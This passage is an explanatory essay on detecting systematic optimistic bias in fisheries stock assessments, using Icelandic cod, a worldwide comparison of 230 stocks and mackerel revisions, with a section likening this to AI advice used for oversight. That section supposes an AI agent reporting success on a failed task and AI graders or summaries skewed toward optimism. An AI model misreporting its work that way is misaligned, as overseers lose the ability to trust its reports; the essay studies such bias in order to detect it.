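# Detecting systematic optimistic bias in model-based advice: methods from fisheries and their use for AI

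## Stock assessments, advice and the cost of optimistic error

A stock assessment is a model-based estimate of the size of one fish population, or stock, its trend and the fishing pressure on it. Governments use these estimates to decide how much their fleets may catch. The US fisheries agency NOAA (2025) describes the models as mathematical representations of a stock that use data on catches, abundance and biology to calculate past abundance and fishing intensity and to project the population forward. In theory, the resulting catch limits stay within what a stock can produce and allow depleted stocks to rebuild (Froese and Pauly, 2024, *Taking stock of global fisheries*).

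Stock estimates that are too high one year and too low the next do limited damage, but estimates that are too high year after year lead a government to overfish while following its own rules. The government may take a long time to notice, because no one ever counts the fish. People who use AI forecasts and reports to supervise risky activities face a similar problem, and fisheries scientists have worked on their version of it for decades.

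### One stock through a year

Icelandic cod is a convenient example because Iceland publishes nearly every step. The Directorate of Fisheries records landings, and samplers measure fish caught with the main types of gear and remove their otoliths, the ear bones whose growth rings show a fish's age. The Marine and Freshwater Research Institute, which carries out the assessment, lists 2,956 otoliths from four main gears for 2025, compared with 14,193 in 2000, though it still rates the sampling as generally good. Research trawling supplies the rest of the data. A spring survey has covered Icelandic waters every March since 1985, and an autumn survey began in 1996. Each survey yields an index, which is a number that should rise and fall with the stock rather than a count of the cod in the sea.

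The model ties these records together by following year classes, the fish born in a single year. This year's five-year-olds are last year's four-year-olds minus those that died, which in its standard form reads:

N(a+1, y+1) = N(a, y) × e^−(F + M)

Here N is the number of fish of age a in year y, F is the rate of death from fishing and M is the rate of death from everything else. The fitting procedure searches for the year-class sizes and fishing rates that best reproduce the catches since 1955 and the survey indices, both broken down by age. The institute has no direct information on M and fixes it at 0.2 for all ages, which means that about 18% of the cod would die each year without fishing.

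Biomass is the number of fish multiplied by their weights. The model estimated that the "reference biomass", the biomass of cod aged four and older, was 997,633 tonnes in 2026. This is a terminal estimate, which means it is for the latest year in the data. The advice is based on this estimate, which has less data behind it than the estimates for earlier years.

A harvest rule then converts the biomass into a catch. Iceland's rule takes 20% of the reference biomass and averages the result with the previous year's quota, which keeps the quota from jumping about. With the figures in the Marine and Freshwater Research Institute's *COD Gadus morhua* (2026), the advice for the fishing year 2026/2027 works out as:

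(0.20 × 997,633 + 203,822) / 2 = 201,674 tonnes

The 20% shrinks in proportion if spawning biomass, the total weight of mature fish, drops below 220,000 tonnes. In 2026, spawning biomass was more than 370,000 tonnes.

The institute published its advice on 12 June, but a minister sets the catch limit. In the previous round, the minister's regulation, Stjórnartíðindi's *Reglugerð um leyfilegan heildarafla og veiðar í atvinnuskyni fiskveiðiárið 2025/2026* (2025), set the limit at 201,385 tonnes, which was the advised 203,822 minus 2,437 for foreign states and other measures. Officials divide the quota among vessels at the end of August, according to the Directorate of Fisheries' *Important Information Regarding the Upcoming Fishing Year* (2026), and the new fishing year opens on 1 September.

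Other governments, and Iceland's own in earlier years, have followed the advice less closely. For 1992/1993 Icelandic scientists recommended 154,000 tonnes of cod, the government set a quota of 205,000, and boats landed roughly 300,000. For North Sea cod in 2026 the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises governments around the North Atlantic, recommended no catch at all. Norway, the EU and the UK agreed on a quota of 14,034 tonnes, which also covers cod west of Scotland and is 44% lower than in 2025, as SeafoodSource's *Norway, EU, UK agree to cut quotas in North Sea* reported. A shrinking stock is therefore weak evidence against the model, because the government may have set the quota above sound advice or boats may have caught more than a sound quota allowed.

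### What a 30% overestimate does to the catch

Suppose the sea holds 1,000,000 tonnes of cod and the model's estimate is 1,300,000. A plain 20% rule gives a catch of 260,000 tonnes. Out of the million tonnes that really exist, that is 26%. In general:

actual share removed = target share × (1 + relative overestimate) = 0.20 × 1.30 = 0.26

Everyone has obeyed the rule, and the official paperwork for the year shows a harvest rate of 20%.

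Iceland's averaging delays the effect, so it protects well against one bad estimate but poorly against several in a row. If the previous quota was 200,000 tonnes, the same overestimate produces a quota of 230,000 tonnes in its first year, or 23% of the true stock. If the overestimate persists and the stock stays the same size, the share rises to 24.5% the next year and then gradually approaches 26%.

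The real case of Icelandic cod is milder. The Marine and Freshwater Research Institute (2018) estimated that year's reference biomass at 1,356,509 tonnes, 13% higher than the 1,198,198 tonnes given for the same year in the 2026 assessment. With the newer figure, the rule would have produced a quota of about 248,600 tonnes for 2018/2019 instead of the actual 264,437. The gap for spawning biomass is wider, at 25%. Part of the difference comes from the institute's 2021 revision of its assessment method, which lowered reference biomass estimates for recent years by about 20%. The institute's current estimate of the 2020 harvest rate is 26.2%.

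That is uncomfortably close to the worked example, but it lies within the expected range of 15% to 27% in ICES's 2021 evaluation of the rule, and spawning biomass is still high compared with the past five decades. After earlier downward revisions, the institute has raised its biomass estimates in each of the past three years.

### Why the true number stays hidden

When a later assessment corrects an earlier one, it replaces one estimate with another. Edgar, Bates and colleagues (2024) point out in *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries* that the accuracy of complex stock models is unknown, because nobody directly observes the true biomass. Such models can have more than 40 parameters and settings, and several combinations of these often fit the data about equally well.

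In Iceland's spring survey of 2019, the cod born in 2014 and 2015 were about as abundant as the long-term average. In 2020 their indices fell to roughly half that, but in 2021 the 2015 year class was well above average in both the surveys and the catch. A year class can't grow in number unless fish arrive from elsewhere, so either the 2020 survey missed many cod or new ones arrived. The institute now thinks it likely that cod swam in from Greenland, and since 2025 its model has included an extra term for that arrival, the thirteenth such event in the model's history. The change raised the spawning biomass estimates from 2021 onward. The biomass estimate also depends on which surveys are included. Leaving out the autumn survey raises it slightly, and leaving out the spring survey raises it more.

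The estimate for the latest year is the least certain because it includes young fish with few records. Cod born in 2012 have been in the catch data since they were three, so by 2025 there were eleven years of records, and the number already landed gives a minimum for how many there must have been. Cod born in 2022, which joined the reference biomass in 2026, had appeared in one year of catches, one autumn survey and four spring surveys. Their average weight in the 2026 catch was also a prediction, since most of that catch was still to come. Each added year of data makes the older estimates more certain but adds a new uncertain one at the end of the series, and the quota depends on that one. Edgar and colleagues compared old and new estimates for 230 stocks and found that, for overfished stocks, the overestimation was mainly in that final year.

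### Random error, directional bias and overconfidence

Errors need a common sign before anyone can say which way they lean. An optimistic error is one that makes the situation look safer than it later proves, and it counts as positive whatever the quantity. A biomass estimate that is too high has a positive error. So does an estimate of fishing pressure that is too low. The institute suspects, for example, that the true Icelandic harvest rate in 2025 was nearer 0.21 than the estimated 0.198; if so, the estimate was about 6% too low and the error is +6%. (Mohn's rho, the usual summary of revisions in fisheries, keeps the raw sign, so for fishing pressure the reader has to turn it round.)

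Three kinds of problem are easy to tell apart in principle, as the invented figures below show. The modeller expects nearly all errors to fall within the stated range.

| Kind of error | Errors over five years (%) | Average (%) | Stated range (%) | Years outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | +12, −9, +4, −14, +7 | 0 | ±20 | 0 |
| Directional bias | +14, +6, +11, +8, +16 | +11 | ±20 | 0 |
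| Overconfidence | +25, −30, +18, −22, +9 | 0 | ±10 | 4 |

Random error cancels over time. With the errors in the first row, a manager allows too much catch in some years and too little in others, and ends up near the target. Directional bias means that errors tend to fall on one side, so they do not cancel. Each error in the second row is within the stated range, so the bias is visible only in the run of plus signs. Overconfidence means that the stated range is too narrow. The estimates in the third row are right on average, but the modeller claimed far more precision than the method had.

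Random error, overconfidence and bias need different remedies. More data reduces random error, and a modeller can correct overconfidence by widening the uncertainty range. A wider range doesn't correct bias if the manager still sets the quota from the middle of it. An assessment can have several of these problems at once. Edgar and colleagues found signs of both bias and overconfidence, since estimates for the same year changed between assessments by much more than the published uncertainty allowed.

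Fisheries bodies recognised the pattern well before that study. ICES's *Call for participants to workshop on catch forecasts from biased assessments (WKFORBIAS)* (2019) noted that revisions should normally vary at random, but that some ICES assessments were revised in the same direction year after year.

### Harm that is slow to reverse

According to the same notice, pessimistic advice means losing catch that the stock could have supplied, while optimistic advice leads to overfishing and can eventually take the stock outside safe biological limits. Optimistic errors can take longer to reverse, because many of the fish that a cautious quota leaves in the water will still be there next year, somewhat larger, while a depleted spawning stock may take decades to rebuild.

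Harm is irreversible when neither correcting the estimate nor changing policy later can restore what was lost. Fisheries more often deal in harm that is very slow to reverse, which can be almost as bad for the people who live off the stock. Icelandic cod is one of the successes. Its spawning biomass fell to a low of about 112,000 tonnes in 1993, after years in which the fleet took around 40% of the reference biomass annually. Iceland adopted a harvest rule for 1995/1996 and cut fishing sharply, but spawning biomass did not reach 327,000 tonnes until 2011. Other stocks, of which northern cod off Newfoundland is the best known, have fared much worse. Edgar and colleagues note that heavily overfished stocks can show little recovery even after fishing falls greatly. One possible reason is an Allee threshold, a level of abundance below which the remaining fish reproduce too poorly to replace themselves.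 A stock can also remain at risk even if managers stop all fishing. For the southern part of the North Sea cod stock, ICES put the chance of being below its biomass limit in 2027 at 44% with zero catch.

Waiting for proof of bias can therefore deplete the stock. If errors were independent from year to year and equally likely to be optimistic or pessimistic, five optimistic errors in a row would happen by chance once in 32 times. Many analysts would want at least that much evidence before calling a model biased. Assume that the stock would hold steady if the fleet took 20% of the fish each year. The 30% overestimate from above raises the actual catch to 26%, which leaves 74 of every 100 fish instead of 80. After five years, if growth and breeding do not make up the difference, the stock is about a third smaller than it would have been. The real delay is longer, because each year's error comes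 to light only as later assessments revise it. Successive assessments also share most of their data and assumptions, so five revisions in the same direction are weaker evidence of bias than five independent ones.

Acting on suspected bias before it is proven can also do harm. When ICES advised catching no North Sea cod for a year, the Shetland Fishermen's Association called this "fleet-ending madness", and a bankrupt fleet may be no easier to bring back than a fish stock. The case for acting before there is proof is strong when a stock is already low, but with one as large as Icelandic cod there is more time to find out whether the suspicion is right.

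### AI advice for oversight

AI advice for oversight is AI output that people rely on to supervise a risky activity. It can be a forecast, such as the probability of a serious cyberattack on a power grid within a year, or a summary of risks that a regulator reads instead of several hundred incident reports. It can also be a grade that one AI system gives another's work for safety or correctness, or an agent's report on its own task, for instance that the software now passes its tests and that nothing outside the assignment changed. An optimistic error here is a probability that is too low, a summary that omits the worst incident, a grade that is too high, or a report of success on a task that failed.

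Such advice has three things in common with a stock assessment. The quantity of interest, whether the real level of risk or the real quality of a piece of work, is hidden at the time. Feedback comes late, and for rare events it may hardly come at all. And the decision has to be made before the feedback arrives. The regulator has to approve or refuse the plant, much as the minister has to set a quota before September. The likeness is closer for some kinds of advice than for others. Nobody will ever find out how many cod there were in 2018, but a forecast can be checked once the event has happened or failed to happen, and an expert with enough time can often check an agent's work directly.

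## Comparing old estimates with later ones

The simplest check for directional bias needs no new data. Each assessment re-estimates a stock's whole history, including years that earlier assessments covered. An analyst with the old reports can take the terminal estimate (the one for the final year) from one report, compare it with a later report's estimate for the same year, and record the size and sign of the difference. A single difference means little, but if the older estimate is more optimistic in most of several dozen comparisons, either the older estimates tended to be too optimistic or the later ones tend to be too pessimistic.

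Anyone with the published reports can compare old estimates with later ones without access to the model, and fisheries scientists have done so for decades. Maguire (1996), cited in Wiedenmann and Jensen (2018), found repeated overestimation of northern cod, the Newfoundland stock that collapsed. Edgar and colleagues extended the comparison to fisheries worldwide.

### How the worldwide comparison worked

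They collected 986 assessments of 230 stocks, covering 128 species or groups of species and most of the world's largest fisheries. For each stock they used the most recent assessment as the benchmark, which left 756 older ones. They compared the terminal estimate in each older assessment with the benchmark's estimate for the same year. Fisheries scientists call the benchmark figure a hindcast estimate because a newer model produces it for a past year.

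Stocks range from a few thousand tonnes to many millions, so the main comparison uses a depletion ratio, B/Bmax, which is spawning biomass divided by the highest spawning biomass in the stock's history. A low ratio means a depleted stock. The maximum is used in place of the biomass the stock would have without fishing, which most assessments don't report. For the 38 stocks with both figures, the two were close, with the maximum 5.8% higher on average. Edgar and colleagues call a stock overfished below a ratio of 0.4 and collapsed below 0.1, though they concede that such thresholds are subjective.

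The error of each old estimate is then a log ratio:

Δ = ln(old estimate / latest estimate for the same year)

A positive Δ means the old estimate was higher than the latest one. If an old assessment gave 113,000 tonnes for some year and the latest one gives 100,000, the ratio is 1.13 and Δ is +0.12.

The comparison uses logarithms because averaging percentages can make ordinary scatter look like bias. Suppose an old estimate is 100. If the latest estimate is 80, the old one looks 25% too high, and if the latest is 125, it looks 20% too low. The two revisions are the same size as factors, but the percentages average +2.5%. The logs are +0.22 and −0.22, which average zero, so converting the average back to a percentage shows no bias.

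### What the old estimates looked like in hindsight

Measured this way, the old depletion ratios were too high for 152 of the 230 stocks, or 66%, and too low for 77. If each ratio had been equally likely to be too high or too low, about 115 would have been too high, give or take 15. That range assumes the errors are independent, which is not quite true for stocks that share an agency or a type of model. On average, the old ratios were 11.5% too high, with a standard error of 2.3%.

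An error of 11.5% would be manageable if it were typical of every stock, but many stocks had much larger errors. Half of the old estimates were either more than 10% below the latest figure or more than 32% above it. In 17% of the older assessments, the estimate was more than one and a half times the latest figure, and in 8.5% it was more than double.

The errors also depended on the state of the stock. Edgar and colleagues fitted a regression that related Δ to seven characteristics, including the stock's depletion, its commercial value, the trend in sea temperature and the number of years between the old assessment and the latest one. The strongest and most robust effect was a combination of depletion and elapsed time. On the fitted curve, estimates made 14 years earlier are twice the latest figure for a stock at a tenth of its maximum. For a stock at its maximum, they are 0.81 times the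 latest figure, so the old advice was too pessimistic. Both values come from the ends of the curve and are not averages over groups of stocks. The researchers also looked for signs that the problem was fading as methods improved and found none.

The most quoted result is a projection. Edgar and colleagues adjusted each stock's latest depletion ratio by that stock's own past bias, scaled to ten years of hindsight, on the assumption that current assessments are as biased as earlier ones. The adjustment raised the number of collapsed stocks from 13 to 24, and the number below a ratio of 0.2, where reproduction often starts to suffer, from 41 to 53. No one has observed the eleven additional collapses. Some of the increase could come from noise in the corrections, which are rough because each stock has only about three old assessments. If more stocks sit just above a threshold than just below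 it, random adjustments push more stocks down across it than up.

In the commentary that accompanied the study, Froese and Pauly wrote that 29% of the stocks that the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization classes as "maximally sustainably fished" are really overfished. They seem to have misread the study's 29% figure. The 12 extra stocks below 0.2 amount to 29% of the 41 already below it, but only about 6% of the 189 above it.

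### Recoveries that later disappeared

The overestimates of overfished stocks were concentrated in the terminal year, so they distorted the trend as well as the level. In the invented figures below, the stock's true depletion ratio stays at 0.30. Each assessment overestimates the ratio by 30% in its terminal year and by 10% in the year before, and is correct for all earlier years.

| Assessment made in | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
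|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.39 | | |
| 2016 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.39 | |
| 2017 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

A manager who reads only the newest row sees a depleted stock that has grown by 30% in two years and is about to leave the overfished category. The next year's row shows the same two-year growth, but starting one year later. This is a phantom recovery, a reported rise that later assessments do not show. It misleads the manager about both how many fish there are and whether the current catch lets the stock rebuild. The error is visible in the 2015 column, where the figure drops from 0.39 to 0.33 to 0.30 in successive rows.

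Edgar and colleagues found this shape in the averages for 93 overfished stocks. Estimates in older assessments generally rose over their last two years, but the latest assessments no longer showed the rise. Froese and Pauly think managers could reasonably have read such curves as permission to catch more. They attribute the overestimates mainly to models that assume depleted stocks are more productive than they are, one of several possible causes. They also ask why agencies that knew of a strong bias, as with North Sea sole, neither corrected the estimate nor drastically widened its range.

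### Whether the latest estimate is the right yardstick

All these comparisons use the latest assessment as the truth. Edgar and colleagues argue that it should be the most accurate on average because it uses the longest data series and its design draws on the most knowledge. Froese and Pauly agree. Steven Cadrin of the University of Massachusetts Dartmouth, a marine scientist with decades of experience in stock assessment, called the findings "invalid", partly because newer estimates may be just as prone to error (Saving Seafood, 2024).

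When a later assessment revises an earlier estimate, at least one of the two estimates must be wrong, but the revision doesn't show which. Suppose a 2020 assessment lowers the estimate of a stock's size in 2015, and an analyst treats the difference as bias in the old estimate. If a 2024 assessment changes the 2015 figure again, the same reasoning makes the 2020 estimate biased too, although the analyst had treated it as the truth. In simulations, where the modeller knows the true stock size, correcting for past revisions can move an estimate further from the truth.

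Still, the later estimate is better informed. Suppose the model first estimates that a year class is large, based on one survey and one year of catches. If those fish then fail to turn up in eight more years of catches and surveys, the later, lower estimate rests on much more data. But the missing fish may have existed and died of something other than fishing, or swum elsewhere. Which explanation the model's results favor depends partly on its assumed rate of natural death, and extra years of data do not necessarily correct that assumption.

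The study has better evidence for its reading than the headline numbers, though this evidence has had less attention. If agencies had moved to methods that give lower figures for all years, the estimates of each stock's historical maximum would have come down as well. But old estimates of the maximum were 1.6% lower than the latest ones (standard error 2.6%), so there was no clear change. Old estimates of terminal biomass were 9.8% higher than the latest ones (standard error 3.3%). The downward revisions fell on years that had once been the last year in the data, which points to a weakness in terminal estimates rather than a general change of scale.

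Using a later assessment as the reference can also hide bias. Assessments made a year apart share nearly all their data and usually their model, so both may be too high by the same amount, and Δ will then be close to zero. Close agreement between successive assessments is therefore poor evidence that either is right. This overlap may be one reason the measured bias for depleted stocks grows as the gap between assessments lengthens.

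Other scientists responded differently from Cadrin. In the same press report, Ray Hilborn, a fisheries professor at the University of Washington, did not call the results invalid but said that many of the proposed remedies were "already in place", since many managers look back at past estimates and correct for a tendency to count too many or too few fish. He saw a larger problem in the lack of any assessment for about half the world's fish stocks. A year earlier, in testimony for a sport-fishing association (*Ray Hilborn presentation*, 2023), he had also said that the Pacific halibut commission has perhaps the best data in the world, yet had twice in 35 years found its assessments off by perhaps a factor of two. According to Bluewin's *Fish are even more endangered than previously thought*, Boris Worm of Dalhousie University, who was not involved in the study, read it as a warning that some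 stocks considered well managed could be worse off than expected.

Hilborn says managers already correct for past bias. If so, either the correction is too small or too few agencies make it, because the average error remains. That conclusion again depends on using the later estimates as the standard. Most of these scientists agree that the errors are large, but they disagree about whether comparing assessments can establish their direction.

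### How sorting can create a pattern

The contrast between depleted and healthy stocks has a separate problem that would exist even if every assessment were unbiased. Edgar and colleagues classify a stock by its depletion ratio in the final year of the latest assessment, which also supplies the denominator of the fraction inside Δ. A random error in that assessment can therefore both move the stock into a different group and make the old estimates look wrong.

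Take a stable stock with a historical maximum of 250 (in thousands of tonnes) and a true biomass of 100, which puts it exactly on the overfished threshold of 0.40. An old assessment got it right. Now noise enters the latest one:

- If the latest estimate is 80, the ratio is 0.32. The stock joins the overfished group, and its old estimate looks 25% too high.
- If the latest estimate is 125, the ratio is 0.50. The stock joins the sustainable group, and its old estimate looks 20% too low.

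With many such stocks, a researcher would find overestimates among the overfished stocks and underestimates among the sustainable ones, even though the old assessments were unbiased. Edgar and colleagues report this pattern. They take it as a sign of technical faults or of modellers tuning models towards what they expect. Both are possible, but some of the pattern would arise without either.

Sorting can also make the effect appear to grow over time. Assessments one year apart share most of their errors, and shared errors cancel in the ratio. When assessments are 14 years apart, they share fewer errors, so more of the latest assessment's error remains to affect both the grouping and Δ.

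It is harder to say how much of the split comes from sorting. An error that scales the whole series by the same factor leaves B/Bmax unchanged, so it can't affect how a stock is classified. The classification also depends on the latest year, while Δ concerns earlier years, for which the latest assessment is more reliable, so an error has to extend back through the series to affect both. For sorting alone to make old estimates look twice as high as they should be, the latest estimates for collapsed stocks would have to be about half the true value on average, even though more than a decade of further data had come in for the years being compared. An error that size is believable for a few stocks at the extreme of a list of 230, but less believable as the whole explanation.

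As a check, the researchers classified stocks by their status five years before the final year, and the results changed little. This largely answers the concern that the uncertain final year of the latest assessment puts stocks in the wrong group. It is less reassuring about errors that persist through a decade or more of the series, if the status five years earlier also came from the latest assessment, as the description suggests. Sorting by the old estimate instead would only reverse the effect, because stocks with estimates that were too high would then tend to fall in the sustainable group. It would be better to sort by a measure that neither estimate uses, such as a survey index that the analyst has kept out of both models.

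Sorting cannot explain the average over all 230 stocks, because it moves stocks between groups without changing any Δ. In the example above, the two logs still cancel. The 11.5% figure is therefore more reliable than the doubling for collapsed stocks.

The evidence for phantom recoveries is affected by a related kind of selection. Suppose assessments in 2008 reported ten depleted stocks as rising. Five really recovered and were above 0.4 by 2018, so the study counts them as sustainable. The other five stayed low and make up the overfished group. Every rise reported in that group was false, even though half of the ten reported rises were real. A manager looking at an upward curve today needs to know what share of all reported rises were real. To find out, an analyst has to list every depleted stock that the old reports described as rising and count how many of those rises still appear in later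 assessments.

### A check with an average error of 3%

In a 2025 analysis of 63 ICES stocks, predicted spawning biomass deviated from the biomass "observed" a year later by three percent on average, which seems to contradict the worldwide study. The German fisheries scientists Zimmermann, Kraus and Kempf (2025) cite this figure as evidence against systematic overestimation in *Has European fisheries management systematically failed?*, which defends ICES against criticism of its advice, mainly on western Baltic stocks.

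The article doesn't say whether the 3% is signed. An average of absolute errors ignores their direction, so it could not rule out a bias to one side. An average absolute error of 3% would also be remarkably small. Edgar and colleagues found that estimates for the same year typically changed by a factor of 1.40 between assessments, and even a single year's forecast would rarely be so close. The 3% is more likely a signed average, in which positive and negative errors cancel. Such an average can hide opposite biases in different groups of stocks. If 21 overfished stocks were overestimated by 15% and 42 healthy ones underestimated by 3%, the average over all 63 would be +3%.

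The time span also matters. The biomass figure for a year later was itself an estimate, from an assessment that shared nearly all its data with the one that made the prediction. Small revisions can also add up. If four successive assessments each showed the previous figure for a given year to be 3% too high, the first would turn out nearly 13% too high. The 63-stock result is therefore compatible both with the 11.5% in the worldwide study, which looked back over much longer periods, and with no bias at all. The analysts would have to publish the 63 signed errors, along with the state of each stock, for anyone to tell which is right.

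Zimmermann and colleagues accept part of the criticism. They write that environmental change in the Baltic makes stock models err towards optimism more often than towards pessimism, though the bias is not deliberate. They add that ICES has included measures against systematic deviations in its assessments since 2020. If those measures work, a small average error in 2025 would result from the correction and provide little evidence about the period before it.

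### One mackerel stock, two opposite errors

In 2025, ICES revised its assessment of north-east Atlantic mackerel after a benchmark, a periodic review in which scientists reconsider the data and the model together. The new model raised the estimate of spawning biomass by 60% and lowered that of fishing mortality by 26% compared with previous assessments (Bartolino, Bjarnason and colleagues, 2025, *Benchmark workshop on mackerel and Norwegian spring-spawning herring (WKBMACNSSH)*). At first sight, this very large revision suggests that the earlier assessments were too pessimistic.

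The main cause was a new assumption about natural mortality. The old model used a rate of 0.15 for mackerel of every age, based on tagging studies from the early 1980s. The new one uses rates that vary with age and are higher overall. If more fish die of natural causes, more must have been alive earlier to leave the same number for fleets and surveys to find. Comparing the pre-2025 assessments that used the old rate with one another could not have exposed this error, because they all shared it.

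Judged by tonnage alone, the old estimates were pessimistic. But the benchmark also raised the limit against which ICES judges a stock, which is the spawning biomass below which it considers reproduction at risk. The table compares the figures for 2024 in ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1–8 and 14, and in Division 9.a* (2024) with those in its *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14 and in divisions 9.a* (2025).

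| | Advice of September 2024 | Advice of September 2025 | Error of the older figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spawning biomass in 2024 (tonnes) | 2,774,753 | 3,165,538 | −12% |
| Limit (tonnes) | 2,000,000 | 3,067,017 | |
| Biomass divided by limit | 1.39 | 1.03 | +34% |
| Catch advised for the following year (tonnes) | 576,958 | 174,357 | |

The same two documents yield a pessimistic error of 12% and an optimistic error of 34%, depending on whether the analyst compares biomass or biomass relative to the limit. The second comparison bears more directly on the advice. In 2024 the stock appeared to be comfortably above the limit. A year later it was barely above it for 2024 and below it for 2025, and ICES cut the advised catch by 70%. (The older biomass figure was a forecast that assumed a catch of 954,112 tonnes. The fleets took about 898,000, which is too small a difference to change the picture.)

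People in the industry and in government research drew opposite lessons. According to FiskerForum's *Re-evaluation indicates mackerel has not been overfished* (2026), Sigurjón Thórðarson, an Icelandic member of parliament and biologist, argued that scientists had underestimated the stock by millions of tonnes and that fleets could have caught as much as 1.4 million tonnes more at its peak. Espen Johnsen and Are Salthaug of Norway's Institute of Marine Research replied in FiskerForum's *Mackerel indicators point downwards* (2026). They wrote that there probably were more mackerel than the old model estimated, but that the sustainable harvest rate falls when the assumed stock rises, so the revision doesn't show that fleets could have caught more. The target fishing rate did fall, from 0.26 to 0.191, which supports at least the direction of that adjustment. Both the old and new models also show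 the stock declining. In the 2025 version, spawning biomass fell from 12.9 million tonnes in 2014 to 2.7 million in 2025.

*North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles* (Jonassen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 ICES advised that fleets could take just under 352,000 tonnes in 2027, more than double the previous advice, because spawning biomass is now above the precautionary limit. A year earlier, ICES had forecast a spawning biomass of 2.75 million tonnes for 2026, well below the limit it was then using. Unless ICES has changed the limit again, that forecast was too pessimistic.

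Other recent revisions have been both upward and downward. The Pelagic Advisory Council (PelAC 2025), a body of fishing industry and environmental groups that advises the EU, notes that the old model for western horse mackerel put the stock below its limit and led to advice for zero catch. A new model from 2024 puts the stock around the much higher level at which managers start to reduce fishing. For blue whiting, ICES advised a 41% cut, partly because it had revised recent biomass downward (World Fishing, *ICES recommends huge quota cuts to Northeast Atlantic mackerel, blue whiting*). These stocks are not a random sample and are too few to overturn the average over 230 stocks. But they show that a revision may come from a changed assumption rather than from better knowledge of how many fish there were, and the sign of Δ does not distinguish the two.

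### What a log of dated estimates must record

An analyst can only make these comparisons if the original records contain more than headline percentages. News reports described the 2026 mackerel advice both as a 102% rise and as an 11% fall, the latter in Le Courrier du Vietnam's *Maquereau : les scientifiques recommandent une baisse des captures de 11% dans l’Atlantique* (2026). Both can be right, since the rise is relative to the previous advice and the fall is apparently relative to what fleets were catching. Ten years later, neither figure would be useful without the tonnage and the baseline.

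The table sets out what an entry needs, using the mackerel advice of 30 September 2025.

| Item | Entry for mackerel | Why a later analyst needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Publication date and last data used | 30 September 2025; catches to 2024, surveys to 2025 | Shows what the scientists could have known |
| Quantity and year | Spawning biomass at spawning time, 2025 | Prevents comparison of unlike figures |
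| Value and stated range | 2,740,823 tonnes (1,984,050 to 3,784,036) | Separates bias from overconfidence |
| Estimate or forecast, with its assumptions | Forecast; assumes a 2025 catch of 755,143 tonnes | Separates a model error from a wrong guess about fishing |
| Model version and fixed assumptions | Model from the 2025 benchmark; natural mortality varies by age | Identifies changes of method |
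| Reference points in force | Limit of 3,067,017 tonnes | Lets the analyst compare status as well as tonnage |
| Status given at the time | Below the limit | Allows sorting without hindsight |
| Advice | No more than 174,357 tonnes in 2026 | Connects the error to its effect on the catch |

Much of this is already public for ICES stocks. ICES's database entry *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14 and Division 9.a* has fields for the assessment year, the type of advice, and the advised value with its upper and lower range, and it links to the full advice sheet. The actual catch also belongs in the log once it is known. Mackerel catches have exceeded the scientific advice by 39% on average since 2010.

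Whoever keeps the log should add new entries without overwriting old ones. When an agency replaces a model, it should also rerun the old model on the new data and log both models' results. The difference between the old model's two results then comes from the data, and the difference between the two models' results on the new data comes from the change of method. Suppose the old model first gave 100 for a certain year, then 90 with the new data, and the new model gives 144. If the log held only the published figures, 100 and 144, the old estimate would appear 31% too low. The extra run shows that the new data lowered the estimate by 10% and the new method then raised it by 60%.

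## Finding what pushes the errors one way

A run of optimistic errors shows that something is wrong with the estimates, but the remedy depends on the cause. Correcting the death rate in a model, for example, won't stop a committee from explaining away pessimistic results, which would take new rules. It makes sense to check the data and assumptions first, because they can produce errors in one direction even when everyone involved is careful and has no stake in the result.

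### Catch rates that stay high while the stock shrinks

Many assessments use the fleet's catch rate, such as tonnes per hour of trawling, as an index of abundance. The usual assumption is that half the fish means half the catch per hour. But crews look for shoals, and as a stock declines the remaining fish often gather in fewer places, where boats can still fill their nets. Fisheries scientists call this hyperstability and often describe it with a power curve:

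catch rate = q × N^β

N is the number of fish and q is a constant. If β is 1, the catch rate is proportional to the stock. If β is 0.5, the catch rate falls only by half when the stock falls to a quarter of its size, so an analyst who assumes proportionality will estimate twice as many fish as there are. If the stock falls to a tenth, the estimate will be more than three times the true number. The error is therefore largest for depleted stocks, where the worldwide comparison also found the largest overestimates.

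Catch rates also rise when crews gain experience or better boats replace old ones. The usual check is a research survey, because the survey vessel tows at planned locations rather than where the skipper expects fish. If catch rates stay steady while the survey index falls and the fleet works a shrinking area, hyperstability is the likely explanation. If catch rates rise everywhere after the fleet buys new equipment, more effective fishing is more likely.

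### Deaths missing from the model

Many assessments hold natural mortality constant, as Iceland's does at 0.2. Suppose hunger or predators raise the rate to 0.5 and the modeller doesn't know. Of 1,000 fish that no one catches, the model forecasts that 819 will be alive a year later. Only 607 are, so the forecast is 35% too high.

The same mistake distorts the comparison of old and new estimates. If a later assessment finds 607 fish and works backwards using a mortality rate of 0.2, it puts the earlier number at 741. The original estimate of 1,000 was right, but it looks 35% too high. An analyst who sees only the revision will blame the old estimate instead of the incorrect mortality rate.

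Large changes in natural mortality do seem to happen. According to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026), the rate for northern cod aged five and over rose from below 0.4 to a peak of 2.5 around 1992–94. At a rate of 2.5, 92% of the fish die in a year. Since 1995 the rate has averaged 0.47 and has been highest when capelin, the small fish that cod eat, were scarce.

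Unreported catches are missing deaths too, but their effect depends on whether the hidden share is steady. If crews always conceal a fifth of what they take, the model reconstructs a stock about a fifth too small, which is a pessimistic error. If concealment starts or grows, the model undercounts recent deaths and its forecast is too high, just as when natural mortality rises. Growing concealment and rising natural mortality are hard to tell apart because in both cases fish disappear without a record. Observers on board help, and so do tagged fish, since a returned tag proves that somebody caught the fish. But tag returns can fail as a check. Canadian scientists used them to estimate the recreational catch of northern cod at 1,921 tonnes a year for 2006–19, but have given no figure since because tag reporting changed unexpectedly.

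### Reproduction at low stock size

In a common model of population growth, a small stock grows fastest in percentage terms because each fish has more food and space. Yearly growth is r × (1 − B/k) × B, where B is the biomass, k is the biomass the sea could support without fishing and r is the maximum growth rate. With r at 0.2, a stock at a tenth of k grows by 18% a year.

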